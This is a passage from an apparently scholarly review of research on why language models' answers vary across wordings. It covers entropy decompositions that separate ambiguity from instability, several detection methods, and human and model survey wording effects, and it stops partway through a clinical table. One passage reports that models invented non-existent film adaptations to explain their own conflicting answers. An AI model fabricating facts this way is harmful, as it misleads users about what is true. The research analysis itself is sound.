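| Question | Disagreement across wordings if it reflects ambiguity | If it reflects a model fault |
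|---|---|---|
| Clear, and the model knows the answer | Low | Low |
| Clear, and the model is guessing | Low | High |
| Ambiguous, and the model knows every valid answer | High | Low, with the same mix of answers each time |

Clear questions on which the model guesses are the most useful test. None of the three studies set out to collect such questions, but Chen and colleagues' data contain some. At the best threshold for Gemma 3 27B on AQuA, the fixed rules flagged 376 of 540 ambiguous questions, but also 46 of 180 clear ones. Of those 46, 22 required counting objects, and many others depended on fine visual detail. Each of these questions has one right answer, but the model had trouble finding it and its answers varied.

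False alarms would be a serious problem where ambiguity is rare. Three-quarters of the AQuA questions in this test were ambiguous. If one in ten were ambiguous and the error rates stayed the same, about 77 percent of the flagged questions would be clear.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues showed Qwen3-4B how its answers had changed under the edits that increased disagreement most, then asked it to give one answer. On AmbigQA, exact-match accuracy rose by 14 points on ambiguous questions and by 18 points, from only 16 percent, on clear ones. They explain that the model's answers to many clear questions are also unstable.

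Disagreement across wordings is therefore not a reliable sign of ambiguity. It appears on clear questions when the model is uncertain, as the fault interpretation predicts. However, "overfitting" is a poor name for it if the model is guessing because it lacks the fact.

None of the studies covers the last row of the table, because none checked whether the model could give every valid answer to its ambiguous questions. Tang and colleagues' procedure could identify questions where the model can, since it involves asking the model each clarified version ten times. If a model that can name both voice actors gave the same mix of names under every faithful rewording, measuring disagreement across wordings would not detect the ambiguity.

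## Specifying each reading and seeing what variation remains

Rewording the snake question leaves open which film the asker means, so a change in the answers may come from either the question's ambiguity or the model. An experimenter can remove much of that doubt by writing a clarified question for each reading, one about the 1967 film of *The Jungle Book* and one about the 2016 film, and asking the model each one several times. If it always names Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film, the variation in its answers to the original question probably came from the ambiguity. If it gives both names for the 1967 film, the answers still vary after the reading is specified, and the model is the more likely cause.

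### Variation between readings and within them

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, turned this comparison into a measurement. It is the method that Tang and colleagues later used as the main rival to CircleClar. A language model writes several clarifications of a question, and the model under test answers each one repeatedly. The entropy of all the answers together then splits into two parts. With *C* for the clarification and *Y* for the answer,

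H(*Y*) = I(*Y*; *C*) + E[H(*Y* | *C*)]

The last term is the average entropy of the answers to a single clarification. The mutual information I(*Y*; *C*) measures how much knowing which clarification the model received helps in predicting its answer. The equation splits up entropy in the same way that the law of total variance splits up variance.

Suppose the two films have equal weight and entropy is measured in bits. If the model always names the right actor for the specified film, the pooled answers have an entropy of 1 bit and the answers for each film have zero entropy, so the choice of film accounts for the whole bit. If the model gives each name half the time, whichever film the question specifies, the pooled entropy is still 1 bit, but all of it comes from variation within each reading.

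Hou and colleagues used the mutual information to detect ambiguous inputs. They tested GPT-3.5 on 200 AmbigQA questions and on AmbigInst, their own set of 25 tasks, 15 of which have ambiguous instructions. One of the ambiguous tasks is to arrange objects "in ascending order", given their size, weight, price and date of manufacture. The table below gives the AUROC for telling ambiguous inputs from clear ones.

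| Score | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of repeated answers | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| The model's own estimate that the input is ambiguous | 0.550 | 0.579 |
| Mutual information, clarifications by a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 0.671 | – |
| Mutual information, clarifications by a GPT model | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Mutual information, clarifications from the dataset | 0.898 | 0.967 |

Most of the ambiguities in AmbigInst are obvious, while many in AmbigQA become apparent only after a search, which probably explains the gap between the columns.

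The last row suggests that better clarifications would bring a large improvement, but part of that improvement may reflect who wrote the clarifications. The ambiguous questions had the annotators' versions, while the clear AmbigQA questions apparently still had several written by a model. A question with only one clarification has a mutual information of exactly zero, yet the clear questions averaged 0.53 in that row, close to the 0.55 they averaged with Llama's clarifications. This method couldn't be used to detect ambiguity, since anyone who has the annotators' readings already knows which questions are ambiguous.

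Clear questions averaged 0.28 even with GPT-4's clarifications, compared with 0.67 for ambiguous ones. Some of that 0.28 is probably wording sensitivity, because every clarification also changes the wording. When Hou and colleagues clarified the already clarified inputs again, the score dropped considerably. That is reassuring, but both rounds used the same prompt to generate clarifications, so both could have missed the same readings.

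Hou and colleagues interpret the second part of the equation as the model's lack of knowledge, but only by assuming that ambiguity is the sole source of irreducible uncertainty in the input. That assumption fails for questions with several correct answers. If a model is asked to name a component of the fire triangle and answers heat, fuel and oxygen equally often, its answers have 1.58 bits of entropy that clarifying the question's meaning would not remove, even though all three answers are correct.

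### One formula with opposite labels

Hou and colleagues call the mutual information aleatoric uncertainty. They borrowed the equation from research on ensembles, where disagreement between models counts as epistemic. They replace the models with clarifications, which reverses the labels. Cox and colleagues replace the models with rewordings and call the disagreement between rewordings epistemic, while Taparia and colleagues call it input ambiguity.

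*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the same equation for any text added to a prompt, whether a clarification, a template or a set of worked examples, and interprets the result as the uncertainty that the added text can reduce. This is the safest interpretation because the equation measures how strongly the answers depend on whatever the experimenter changed, not whether the change altered the meaning.

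Hou and colleagues' own experiments illustrate the danger. For Natural Questions and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, they generated "clarifications" with a prompt that asked for rewordings with the same meaning. In most of this work they used only the total entropy, for which the distinction hardly matters. But they also present one mathematics problem as a case of aleatoric uncertainty. In it, John spends 6 hours boating and half that time swimming, and watches three 2-hour shows. The problem continues with "This was 30% of the time he spent" and gives sightseeing as another 40%. John spent 8 hours sightseeing if "this" covers only the shows, and 20 hours if it covers all three activities.

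The problem is ambiguous, and the paraphrases may have settled on different readings, as a language model's paraphrases often do. For a clear problem, however, the same calculation would count sensitivity to wording as ambiguity.

### A split with three levels

An experimenter can avoid the confusion by varying the reading and the wording separately. Each reading gets several clarifications that differ only in wording, and the model answers each of them several times. With *R* for the reading and *W* for the wording, the entropy divides into three parts:

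H(*Y*) = I(*Y*; *R*) + I(*Y*; *W* | *R*) + H(*Y* | *R*, *W*)

The first part is the information the reading gives about the answer. The second is the additional information the wording gives once the reading is known. The third is the entropy that remains across repeated runs of the same text. These parts always add up to the total because they come from applying the two-part equation twice.

Take the snake question with two equally weighted readings and two equally weighted wordings of each. Suppose the model answers as follows every time:

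| Reading | Wording | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 film | First | A: Sterling Holloway |
| 1967 film | Second | A: Sterling Holloway |
| 2016 film | First | B: Scarlett Johansson |
| 2016 film | Second | C: Bill Murray |

Half of the answers are A, a quarter are B and a quarter are C, so the total entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Once the film is known, the entropy is 0 for the 1967 film and 1 bit for the 2016 film, an average of 0.5 bits. The reading therefore accounts for 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 bit. Once the wording is also known, the answer is certain, so the wording accounts for the other 0.5 bits and the leftover is 0.

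The full bit of variation from the reading is legitimate, since the two films have different voice actors. The half bit from the wording is a fault in the model, which names the wrong actor for the 2016 film under one of the two wordings.

Simpler designs would miss or misattribute that half bit. An experimenter who treated the four texts as four clarifications would attribute all 1.5 bits to ambiguity. One who used only the first wording of each reading would find 1.0 bit of ambiguity and conclude the model was perfectly stable. Pooling the two wordings of each reading would give 1.0 and 0.5 bits, but the 0.5 bits would look like random variation between runs.

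The extra level multiplies the number of runs, and each information term has the same small-sample bias as the wording share.

### Readings and answers in a patient database

The question "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" has several readings that are easy to miss. "Over 18" can refer to a patient's age now or at diagnosis, and the diagnosis can be the first one or any one. Each reading requires a different query in SQL, the language that most databases use. These queries may all run without an error and return a believable number.

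*Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) uses this example to introduce CLUES, a method for deciding whether such a question needs clarification or the model's output needs review. The model writes several readings of the question, then three SQL queries for each. A program runs the queries and turns the results into sentences.

The researchers then build a graph in which every reading and every answer is a point. A language model rates the similarity of each pair of readings and each pair of answers from 0 to 1, and the rating sets the strength of the link between the two. Each answer also has a link of strength 1 to the reading it came from.

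Two scores are computed from this graph. The ambiguity score is the entropy of the part of the graph that contains the readings. It is near zero if all the readings amount to the same question and high if they are distinct. The instability score is meant to capture how much the answers vary once the reading is fixed. Both scores use von Neumann entropy, which is computed from a table of similarities rather than from separate groups, so two answers can count as partly alike.

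#### Why subtraction fails

Subtracting the entropy of the readings from the entropy of the whole graph is not a sound way to get the instability score, because the result can be negative, and a negative amount of leftover variation has no meaning. Subtraction gave a negative score in 53 percent of cases on AmbigQA and 60 percent on a clinical dataset. This could not happen with ordinary entropy, because a reading and an answer together are at least as uncertain as the reading alone. It can happen with von Neumann entropy on these graphs because links lower the entropy, and answers can supply links that the readings lack. If two distinct readings lead to the same answer, that answer connects them in the whole graph, which can then have a lower entropy than the readings on their own.

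Ziletti and D'Ambrosi instead use the Schur complement, an operation on tables of numbers that works much like adjusting for age before comparing children's heights. Two ten-year-olds may be similar in height only because they are the same age. Someone who subtracts the height expected at each age can see what similarity is left. Here the answers take the place of the children and the readings take the place of age:

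*S* = *W*answers − *W*links (*W*readings)⁻¹ *W*links′

*W*answers holds the similarities among answers, and *W*readings holds the similarities among readings. *W*links records which answer came from which reading, and the prime swaps that table's rows and columns. The remainder *S* is the similarity among answers that their readings don't explain. The researchers remove any negative components from *S* and compute its entropy, which can't fall below zero.

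The published steps, followed literally, seem to fail when two readings have nothing in common and the model gives one steady answer to each. The subtraction then leaves almost no similarity, so the entropy step would treat the answers as unrelated and return a score near the maximum when it should be near zero. The reported results suggest that the actual program behaves better, but anyone who reuses the method should test it on such a case first.

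#### Results on AmbigQA

Ziletti and D'Ambrosi tested five models on 300 AmbigQA questions. They used two or three of the annotators' readings of each question and sampled three answers per reading. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reading that produced it, and a model failed a question if fewer than 80 percent of its answers were right. The table compares how well the instability score and the entropy of all the answers predict failure. Its last column gives the difference in accuracy between questions with low and high instability, counting only questions with above-median entropy.

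| Model | AUROC, entropy of all answers | AUROC, instability | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.663 | 0.770 | 59.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.641 | 0.702 | 45.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.538 | 0.659 | 41.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.501 | 0.533 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.476 | 0.506 | 6.2 |
| All five | 0.550 | 0.627 | 35.5 |

In the pooled data, the models were right on 56.6 percent of the high-entropy questions with low instability and 21.1 percent of those with high instability, although both groups would look equally uncertain on the usual measure. The difference comes almost entirely from three models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B, neither score was much better than chance.

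Every question in this test had at least two readings, so the results don't show whether the ambiguity score can tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. The standard for success is also so strict that a model that can answer correctly for the 1967 film but not for the 2016 film fails the snake question, however consistent its answers are. Many of the failures must therefore be gaps in knowledge. Each reading appeared in only one wording, so a model whose answer would change under another wording could still look stable.

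#### Results on clinical queries

The advantage was larger on 109 questions about patient records, which five models answered at four sampling temperatures. The AUROC was 0.762 for instability and 0.600 for the entropy of all answers. Instability was the better predictor in 17 of the 20 settings. The three exceptions all involved Gemini 3 Pro, whose errors tended to be consistent.

Much of that advantage depends on how heavily the researchers smooth the similarities, which merges near neighbors, before computing entropy. At their chosen level, the ordinary entropy scores 0.601, but with a fifth as much smoothing it scores 0.742, against 0.746 for instability. They chose the level by a rule that didn't involve the results, which is good practice, but the gap is narrow when each score uses its best setting, with instability at 0.765 and entropy at 0.742. The AmbigQA figures use the same heavy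 smoothing, so their gap may be inflated too.

In a test closer to real use, the model had to find the readings itself, and only one final answer counted. Ordinary entropy was then the slightly better predictor (0.687 to 0.648), though the difference could be chance. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi divided the queries at the median of each score and proposed a response for each combination:

| Ambiguity | Instability | Proposed response | Error rate |
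|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Answer | 1.5% |
| High | Low | Clarify the question | 3.3% |
| Low | High | Review the output | 3.8% |
| High | High | Do both | 8.9% |

The last group has 25 percent of the queries and 51 percent of the errors, so a reviewer who checked only that group would catch about twice as many errors as one who checked a random quarter. A fairer comparison would be with the quarter of queries with the highest ordinary entropy, which might contain just as many errors.

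Clarification is also unlikely to fix the errors in the second group. In the same experiment, models answered both the original questions and versions that a model had rewritten to resolve their ambiguities. With the rewrites, average accuracy rose from 94.7 to 95.4 percent when the models had no retrieved reference material, but fell from 96.9 to 95.6 percent when they did. These results give no sign that ambiguity caused many of the errors, though a real user might choose a better reading than an automatic rewrite does.

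### Graded similarity and ambiguous words

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) presents Spectral Uncertainty, a method that also uses von Neumann entropy but keeps Hou and colleagues' two-part split. The paper's example is "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could mean a team (the New York Yankees) or a player (Yogi Berra). The method represents every answer by its embedding, computes the entropy of all the answers together, and subtracts the average entropy of the answers to each clarification. Both quantities are computed from the same answers, and pooling answers can't bring the entropy below that average, so the difference is never negative. This makes Spectral Uncertainty much simpler than CLUES.

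Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, also locate the ambiguity within the input. In their method, ShaQ, a model marks the ambiguous phrases and writes several clarifications of each. ShaQ then divides the mutual information among the phrases.

The value of clarifying one phrase depends on which others are already clear. "How tall is the tallest building in the city?" doesn't specify which city or whether antennas count. Suppose that naming the city alone would remove 0.4 bits of entropy, settling the antennas alone would remove 0.2, and doing both would remove 0.8. Naming the city then removes 0.4 bits if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, while settling the antennas removes 0.2 or 0.4. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain, averages over the possible orders and gives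 0.5 to the city and 0.3 to the antennas, which add up to 0.8. Counting only what each phrase contributes after the other is clear would give 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1.0, more than the 0.8 bits removed.

Both studies reran Hou and colleagues' method for comparison. The table gives the AUROC for detecting ambiguous AmbigQA questions.

| Study | Answering model | Hou and colleagues' method | New method |
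|---|---|---|---|
| Walha and colleagues | Phi-4 14B | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Walha and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.595 | 0.604 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4 | 0.607 | 0.658 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.646 | 0.636 |
| Lee and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.634 | 0.642 |
| Lee and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.648 |

None of the reruns came near the original 0.717. This isn't a failed replication, because the models and prompts differed and Lee and colleagues used only three clarifications with five answers each. But it does suggest that other researchers using the method can expect 0.60 to 0.65. Several of the differences between methods are also too small to draw conclusions from, given samples of only about 200 questions.

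The improvement was much larger on AmbigInst, where Spectral Uncertainty scored about 0.86 for both models, compared with 0.72 and 0.70 for the older method. Embeddings seem to account for some of this gain, since an entropy computed from embeddings without any clarifications reached 0.76 for Phi-4, which also beat the older method. Relying on embeddings also exposes the method to their problems with numbers and negation.

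On 150 sentence pairs from AmbiEnt, ShaQ scored 0.777 and Hou and colleagues' method scored 0.554. These scores are for whole inputs. Neither AmbiEnt nor AmbigQA labels which words are ambiguous, so the claim that ShaQ finds the right words rests mainly on examples. In one, from a staged medical interview, ShaQ marked "pretty dark", a patient's description of phlegm, and the doctor then asked whether there was blood in it. There is no count of how often ShaQ marked phrases that caused no difficulty.

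Lee and colleagues also had a language model play a user who revises ambiguous questions. ShaQ's hints led to shorter edits than a semantic entropy score for the whole question did, but lowered the entropy of the answers only slightly more. With the hints, entropy fell from about 0.375 to 0.337 after an average of 5.5 changed words. With only the score, it fell to 0.342 after 6.5.

A deeper problem is that ShaQ can't represent overlap between related phrases. In Lee and colleagues' main example, a man in a suit walks into "the bank". If "the man" turns out to be a bank robber, "the bank" can't be a riverbank, so clarifying one phrase should leave less to gain from clarifying the other. But ShaQ writes the clarifications of each phrase independently and gives every combination equal weight, including the robber at the riverbank. Under those conditions, clarifying both phrases together must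 provide at least as much information as the sum of what clarifying each alone provides. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent combinations can occur and suggest filtering them out.

### Choosing whether to answer, ask or abstain

*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) describes Belief-Augmented Generation, in which a model diagnoses the variation in its own answers and uses that diagnosis to choose a response. The model first gives ten answers to a question. It is then given the question again with all ten answers and decides whether to reply, ask for clarification or decline. The instructions tell it to ask a clarifying question if the answers are based on different interpretations, and to abstain if they contain conflicting facts.

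The experiment covered six models and 1,832 AmbigQA questions. For each question, one of the annotators' readings was chosen as what the user meant, and Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user, answering any clarifying question based on that reading. In the fuller version, the tested model sampled ten more answers after the user's reply and could still abstain.

Accuracy was on average 18.5 percentage points higher with the best of three prompts for each model than with ordinary answering. Qwen3 8B improved from 33.1 to 60.2 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 59.1 to 69.8 percent. These figures exclude questions on which the model abstained, so a model can raise its accuracy by abstaining on the hard ones. Abstaining was the main source of the Qwen3 models' improvement.

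The models were good at deciding when to abstain. Without the method, Qwen3 14B would have been right on 68.5 percent of the questions it answered directly and 12.2 percent of those it declined. When it decided without seeing its ten answers, the gap was much smaller, with figures of 45.2 and 19.6 percent.

Choosing when to ask went less well. The table shows what share of the questions in each group were ambiguous.

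| Model | Asked, without seeing its answers | Asked, after seeing them | Answered directly, after seeing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.5% | 55.1% | 52.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 53.8% | 56.4% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 58.1% | 55.9% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.1% | 57.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 69.0% | 61.3% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.7% | 63.9% | 53.6% |

After seeing their answers, most of the models asked about ambiguous questions only slightly more often than about clear ones. For four of the six, ambiguous questions made up a larger share of the questions they asked about when they had *not* seen the answers. This may be because they asked less often then and kept to the obvious cases. Still, the pattern is what Tomov and colleagues' proof would suggest.

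Baan and colleagues found that one cause of the mistakes was treating a false answer as a separate reading. When the ten answers named different actors for the same role, models sometimes made up film adaptations to explain the difference, then produced a question about which one the user meant. The clarifying questions were generally more useful when the answers included context, such as "in the US" in one and "in Canada" in another. Prompts for short answers reduced the compute needed for generation but often removed this context. The researchers conclude that telling factual errors from alternative interpretations "remains challenging".

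Specifying the intended reading often doesn't help a model that lacks the fact needed to answer. When models received the annotators' clarified question at the start, accuracy rose only from 33.1 to 33.7 percent for Qwen3 8B, but from 59.1 to 68.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. After a clarifying exchange, the entropy of answers fell by 54 percent for Gemini and 1.7 percent for OLMo 3 7B. This drop in entropy is another way to compare variation between readings with variation within them, and it suggests that most of OLMo's variation had little to do with ambiguity.

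Tang and colleagues later tested Belief-Augmented Generation on the same three-way choice and found that it usually did little better than giving the same response to every question. Most of the scores they tried, including Hou and colleagues', were close to chance at detecting ambiguity. But they were testing for model ambiguity, which depends on the valid answers a given model can produce. Almost all the questions had several readings, so a method that separates ambiguous questions from clear ones could still do poorly on that test. The result matters most for a system that has to act on what its own model can answer.

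### Missing readings, weights and leaks

An experimenter who leaves out a reading can mistake ambiguity for instability. "When did the first Harry Potter film come out in the UK?" specifies the country but not whether the asker means the London premiere or the general release. If a model gives each date half the time, 1 bit of entropy remains within what was treated as a single reading, though both dates are right. Tang and colleagues' uniqueness condition would rule out such a clarification, but only if someone notices the second date.

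The analysis can also remove valid readings. Hou and colleagues discard a clarification if every answer to it amounts to "unknown", because they consider it probably invalid, but it may be a valid reading that the model can't answer. If a model can answer only for the 1967 film and responds "unknown" for the 2016 film, discarding the 2016 reading leaves one clarification with one consistent answer, and the snake question looks unambiguous.

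A model may also ignore a clarification. When Baan and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B clarified questions, 33.7 percent of its answers were right for the reading in question, and another 6.6 percent were right only for a different reading. If the model names Scarlett Johansson for both films, its answers don't vary between readings or within them, so both scores are zero even though the question is ambiguous and the model is wrong about one of the films. To catch this, the experimenter has to check whether each answer is right for the reading the model was given, as Ziletti and D'Ambrosi did.

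The weights of the readings are usually arbitrary. In the case with answers A, B and C, the two films had equal weight. If nine askers in ten mean the 1967 film, the reading accounts for 0.47 bits instead of 1.0, and the wording for 0.1 instead of 0.5, even though the model's answers to each text haven't changed. In practice, the weights often depend on how many clarifications a model writes for each reading. If it writes three about the 1967 film and one about the 2016 film, the 1967 film gets three-quarters of the weight. Reporting the answers to each reading separately avoids the problem, because those figures don't depend on the weights.

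Clarifications can also make the model look more knowledgeable than it is. A clarification that names the right actor gives away the answer, but a smaller hint can also help the model guess. "Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film, where the character is female?" identifies the right film but also rules out most of the wrong names. A model that was guessing may now answer consistently, and the experimenter would attribute the change to the removal of ambiguity.

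A control can show how much of the effect comes from the added text. The experimenter adds a true detail to a clear question without narrowing its meaning, such as noting in the Lloyd Webber question that December 10, 1993 was a Friday. If such details reduce variation in the answers as much as real clarifications do for ambiguous questions, the reduction probably comes from the extra words, not the choice of a reading.

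## Questions with no answer key: opinions, moral judgements and clinical cases

The tests so far mostly depend on someone knowing which answers are valid. They are much less useful for a question such as whether a government should forbid speeches against democracy, because reasonable people disagree and both "yes" and "no" are acceptable. A model that answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to another therefore passes a check against the set of valid answers.

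When rewording a question changes a model's answer, the change may be a fault even if the question has no correct answer. The model may be reproducing both sides of a real debate, the new wording may draw attention to a different consideration (a change of framing), or the model may be unstable. Measuring accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, because neither answer is an error, but an experimenter can still ask whether there was a good reason for the change. Someone who changes sides on free speech because a question says "view" instead of "thoughts" has no good reason to, even though people on both sides may be reasonable.

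### How wording changes people's answers

In 1941, the survey researcher Donald Rugg asked half of a sample, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half got the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Not allowing something amounts to forbidding it, so the same share of each half should have opposed the speeches. But 75 percent of the first half said the country should not allow them, while only 54 percent of the second half said it should forbid them.

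Each person saw only one version. If the two halves were alike, at least 21 percent of people would have contradicted themselves had they answered both. The true share could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* quotes Rugg's explanation that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. On this account, the word changes the framing by bringing a relevant consideration to mind. Others have suggested that fewer people are willing to endorse "forbid" simply because it sounds harsher.

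*Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016) cites a meta-analysis that confirmed the pattern across many yes-or-no questions, although some studies found no effect or the reverse. In the paper's own experiment, 31,112 people in Utrecht used an online tool that compares voters' opinions with those of political parties. Changing words such as "allow" to "ban" moved the average answer by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and adding "not" moved it by 0.02. For "allow" and "ban", the effect was roughly 0.15 points among people with the least education and political interest, and close to zero among those with the most.

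Holleman and colleagues also report that the effect of wording varied greatly between statements. But the range they give appears to come from differences in the statements' average answers rather than in the effect of wording, so it only weakly supports the claim.

### The same changes put to models

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, gave nine models 2,578 pairs of survey questions and collected 50 answers to each question. Some pairs differed in ways known to change people's answers. In 40 of these, one question used "forbid" and the other used "allow". Other pairs differed only in misspellings that people can easily read, such as "pvarite citziens".

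No model reacted as people do to all five kinds of change that sway people's answers, and every model's answers shifted significantly with some misspellings. Llama 2 chat models, which were trained on human feedback, generally reacted less than the base models to changes that sway people and more to misspellings.

A model's uncertainty was also a poor guide to which of its opinions would change. Tjuatja and colleagues measured the entropy of the answers to each original question. In seven of the nine models, entropy had no relation to how much the answers shifted when the wording changed.

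Some of the pairs are poor tests of wording. In one pair, the first question is whether voting is a privilege that can be limited, and the second is whether it is a fundamental right that should not be forbidden in any way. Someone who considers voting a right but would deny it to some prisoners could answer "no" to both. The misspellings are better evidence of instability because they give no reason for the answer to change.

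Models may also favor "yes" or "no" whatever the question. People tend to agree with statements put to them, but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to answer "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. Tests in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) suggest that the direction depends on the model, with some strongly favoring "yes" and others "no".

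A model with a general preference for "no" would reproduce Rugg's result. It would answer "no" both when asked whether to allow the speeches and when asked whether to forbid them, for a reason unrelated to free speech. Matching the human pattern is therefore weak evidence that a model responds to wording for the same reasons as people.

In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reran 12 published experiments with ten newer models and compared the results with the human findings. One was a classic test of framing, in which people prefer a sure option when outcomes are described as gains and a gamble when the same outcomes are described as losses. Across all 12 experiments, the models' results agreed with the human findings on whether an effect existed, and in which direction, about 36 to 59 percent of the time, depending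 on the model and its instructions for playing a participant.

Agreement on the size of the effects was much lower, from −0.01 to 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Part of the difficulty is that human effects also vary. The framing effect was 1.05 in the original experiment but 0.31 in one later analysis, though the two figures use slightly different measures.

Human-like sensitivity to wording is acceptable in a model for some uses but not others. Researchers simulating survey respondents need a model that responds to "forbid" as people do, but someone who wants advice does not benefit from a model that shares this weakness, which survey designers try hard not to trigger.

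Human wording effects are still useful for choosing test questions. If a change sways people, the two versions may differ slightly in meaning, so a model that also changes its answer is not clearly wrong. Changes that people ignore make a fairer test. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a good example from Oh and Demberg's 2025 work on moral dilemmas. Relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" has no obvious moral relevance, but it reversed many of the preferences that GPT models had shown.

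### Whether models have stable opinions

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) argue that many opinions attributed to models are products of the test format. They used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 propositions, four levels of agreement and no neutral option. They tested ten models without forcing them to choose, and even the most compliant one gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 of these invalid replies, 63 presented arguments for both sides.

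Most earlier studies had instructed the model to pick an option. This can produce an opinion where there was none, as it can with people. In a 1947 American survey that offered four possible replies, 70 percent of respondents gave an opinion on the "Metallic Metals Act", a law that did not exist.

Röttger and colleagues then tried ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and the same text with "view" in place of "opinion". With random sampling turned off, Mistral 7B gave contradictory answers on 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. When asked for its "thoughts", for example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral, but it disagreed when asked for its "view".

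Changing from multiple choice to free text reversed the majority answer on 23 propositions for Mistral and 19 for GPT-3.5. Every reversal was from agreement to disagreement. If the models had been choosing at random, some reversals should have gone the other way, so the change in format probably pushed the answers toward disagreement.

Both models still stayed in the economically left and socially libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings, though their positions within it moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's 2020 positions. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 study by David Rozado in which models' political leanings also kept the same direction across different questionnaires.

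Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, make the strongest case for stability. They had GPT-4 generate more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, including rewordings and translations, and gave some of them to 165 people. They read all the English rewordings and, of the 657 on controversial topics, removed three that subtly changed the meaning. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were at least as consistent as the people, across rewordings and across related questions on one topic. The models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as national parks.

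The comparison with people is less favorable to the models than it looks, because Moore and colleagues scored models by the probabilities they gave each option but people only by the answers they chose. Someone who says "yes" to half of the rewordings and "no" to the other half gets an inconsistency score of 0.46, the maximum for two options. A model that moves between 60 percent "yes" and 60 percent "no" would score only about 0.07, although its most likely answer changes just as often.

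The same scoring may help explain why base models were usually more consistent than chat models. A model that divides its probability evenly on every question gets a perfect consistency score without expressing an opinion. Moore and colleagues say that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for having a value.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the full text of an option instead of its number. These changes often shifted the models' average answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

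A shift of 0.114 is only about a third of the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree" on the four-point scale. It is enough to undermine a claim that a model's values are closest to those of Brazil or Germany, but it does not show that the model's answers switched between agreement and disagreement.

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a study in which models chose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. The study's main findings did not hold up once indifference was an allowed answer. As with the Political Compass Test, some of the apparent preferences depended on forcing the models to choose.

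The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. A model's overall political leaning can stay the same across many changes of wording even when its answers to individual propositions change, just as average accuracy can stay steady while individual grades change. The evidence therefore supports a claim like "this model leans left on this questionnaire" more than one like "this model opposes euthanasia". Röttger and colleagues likewise recommend limiting claims to the setting tested. All of these models are now old, and later ones may be steadier.

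### When rewording changes a diagnosis

Clinical cases fall between factual questions and opinions. A patient has some condition, but the description may not be enough to identify it, and competent doctors can disagree.

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 multiple-choice questions from two medical datasets, MedQA and DiagnosisQA. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten rewordings of each question, for example by replacing medical terms with everyday ones or making active sentences passive. It had to keep facts such as doses and disease severity the same.

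The rewordings then went through several checks:

1. Three entailment models compared each rewording with the original in both directions, and at least two had to accept it. Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed.
2. Two LLM judges and one clinician reviewed these separately. The clinician did not see the judges' verdicts.
3. The clinician looked again at the 23 that the judges had rejected and restored eight of them, leaving 1,761.

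This is more careful than most studies of wording, though one clinician can miss things a second would notice. Alkaeed and colleagues chose entailment over embedding similarity partly because they misread Morris and colleagues' 38 percent figure as the share of edits that changed the meaning. The choice is still sensible because embeddings handle negation badly.

On average, 7 to 17 percent of the rewordings changed a model's answer, depending on the model and dataset. The table shows five of the models. Its last two columns give the share of questions that a model answered correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others.

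| Model | Rewordings that changed the answer: DiagnosisQA | MedQA | Questions right under only some wordings: DiagnosisQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
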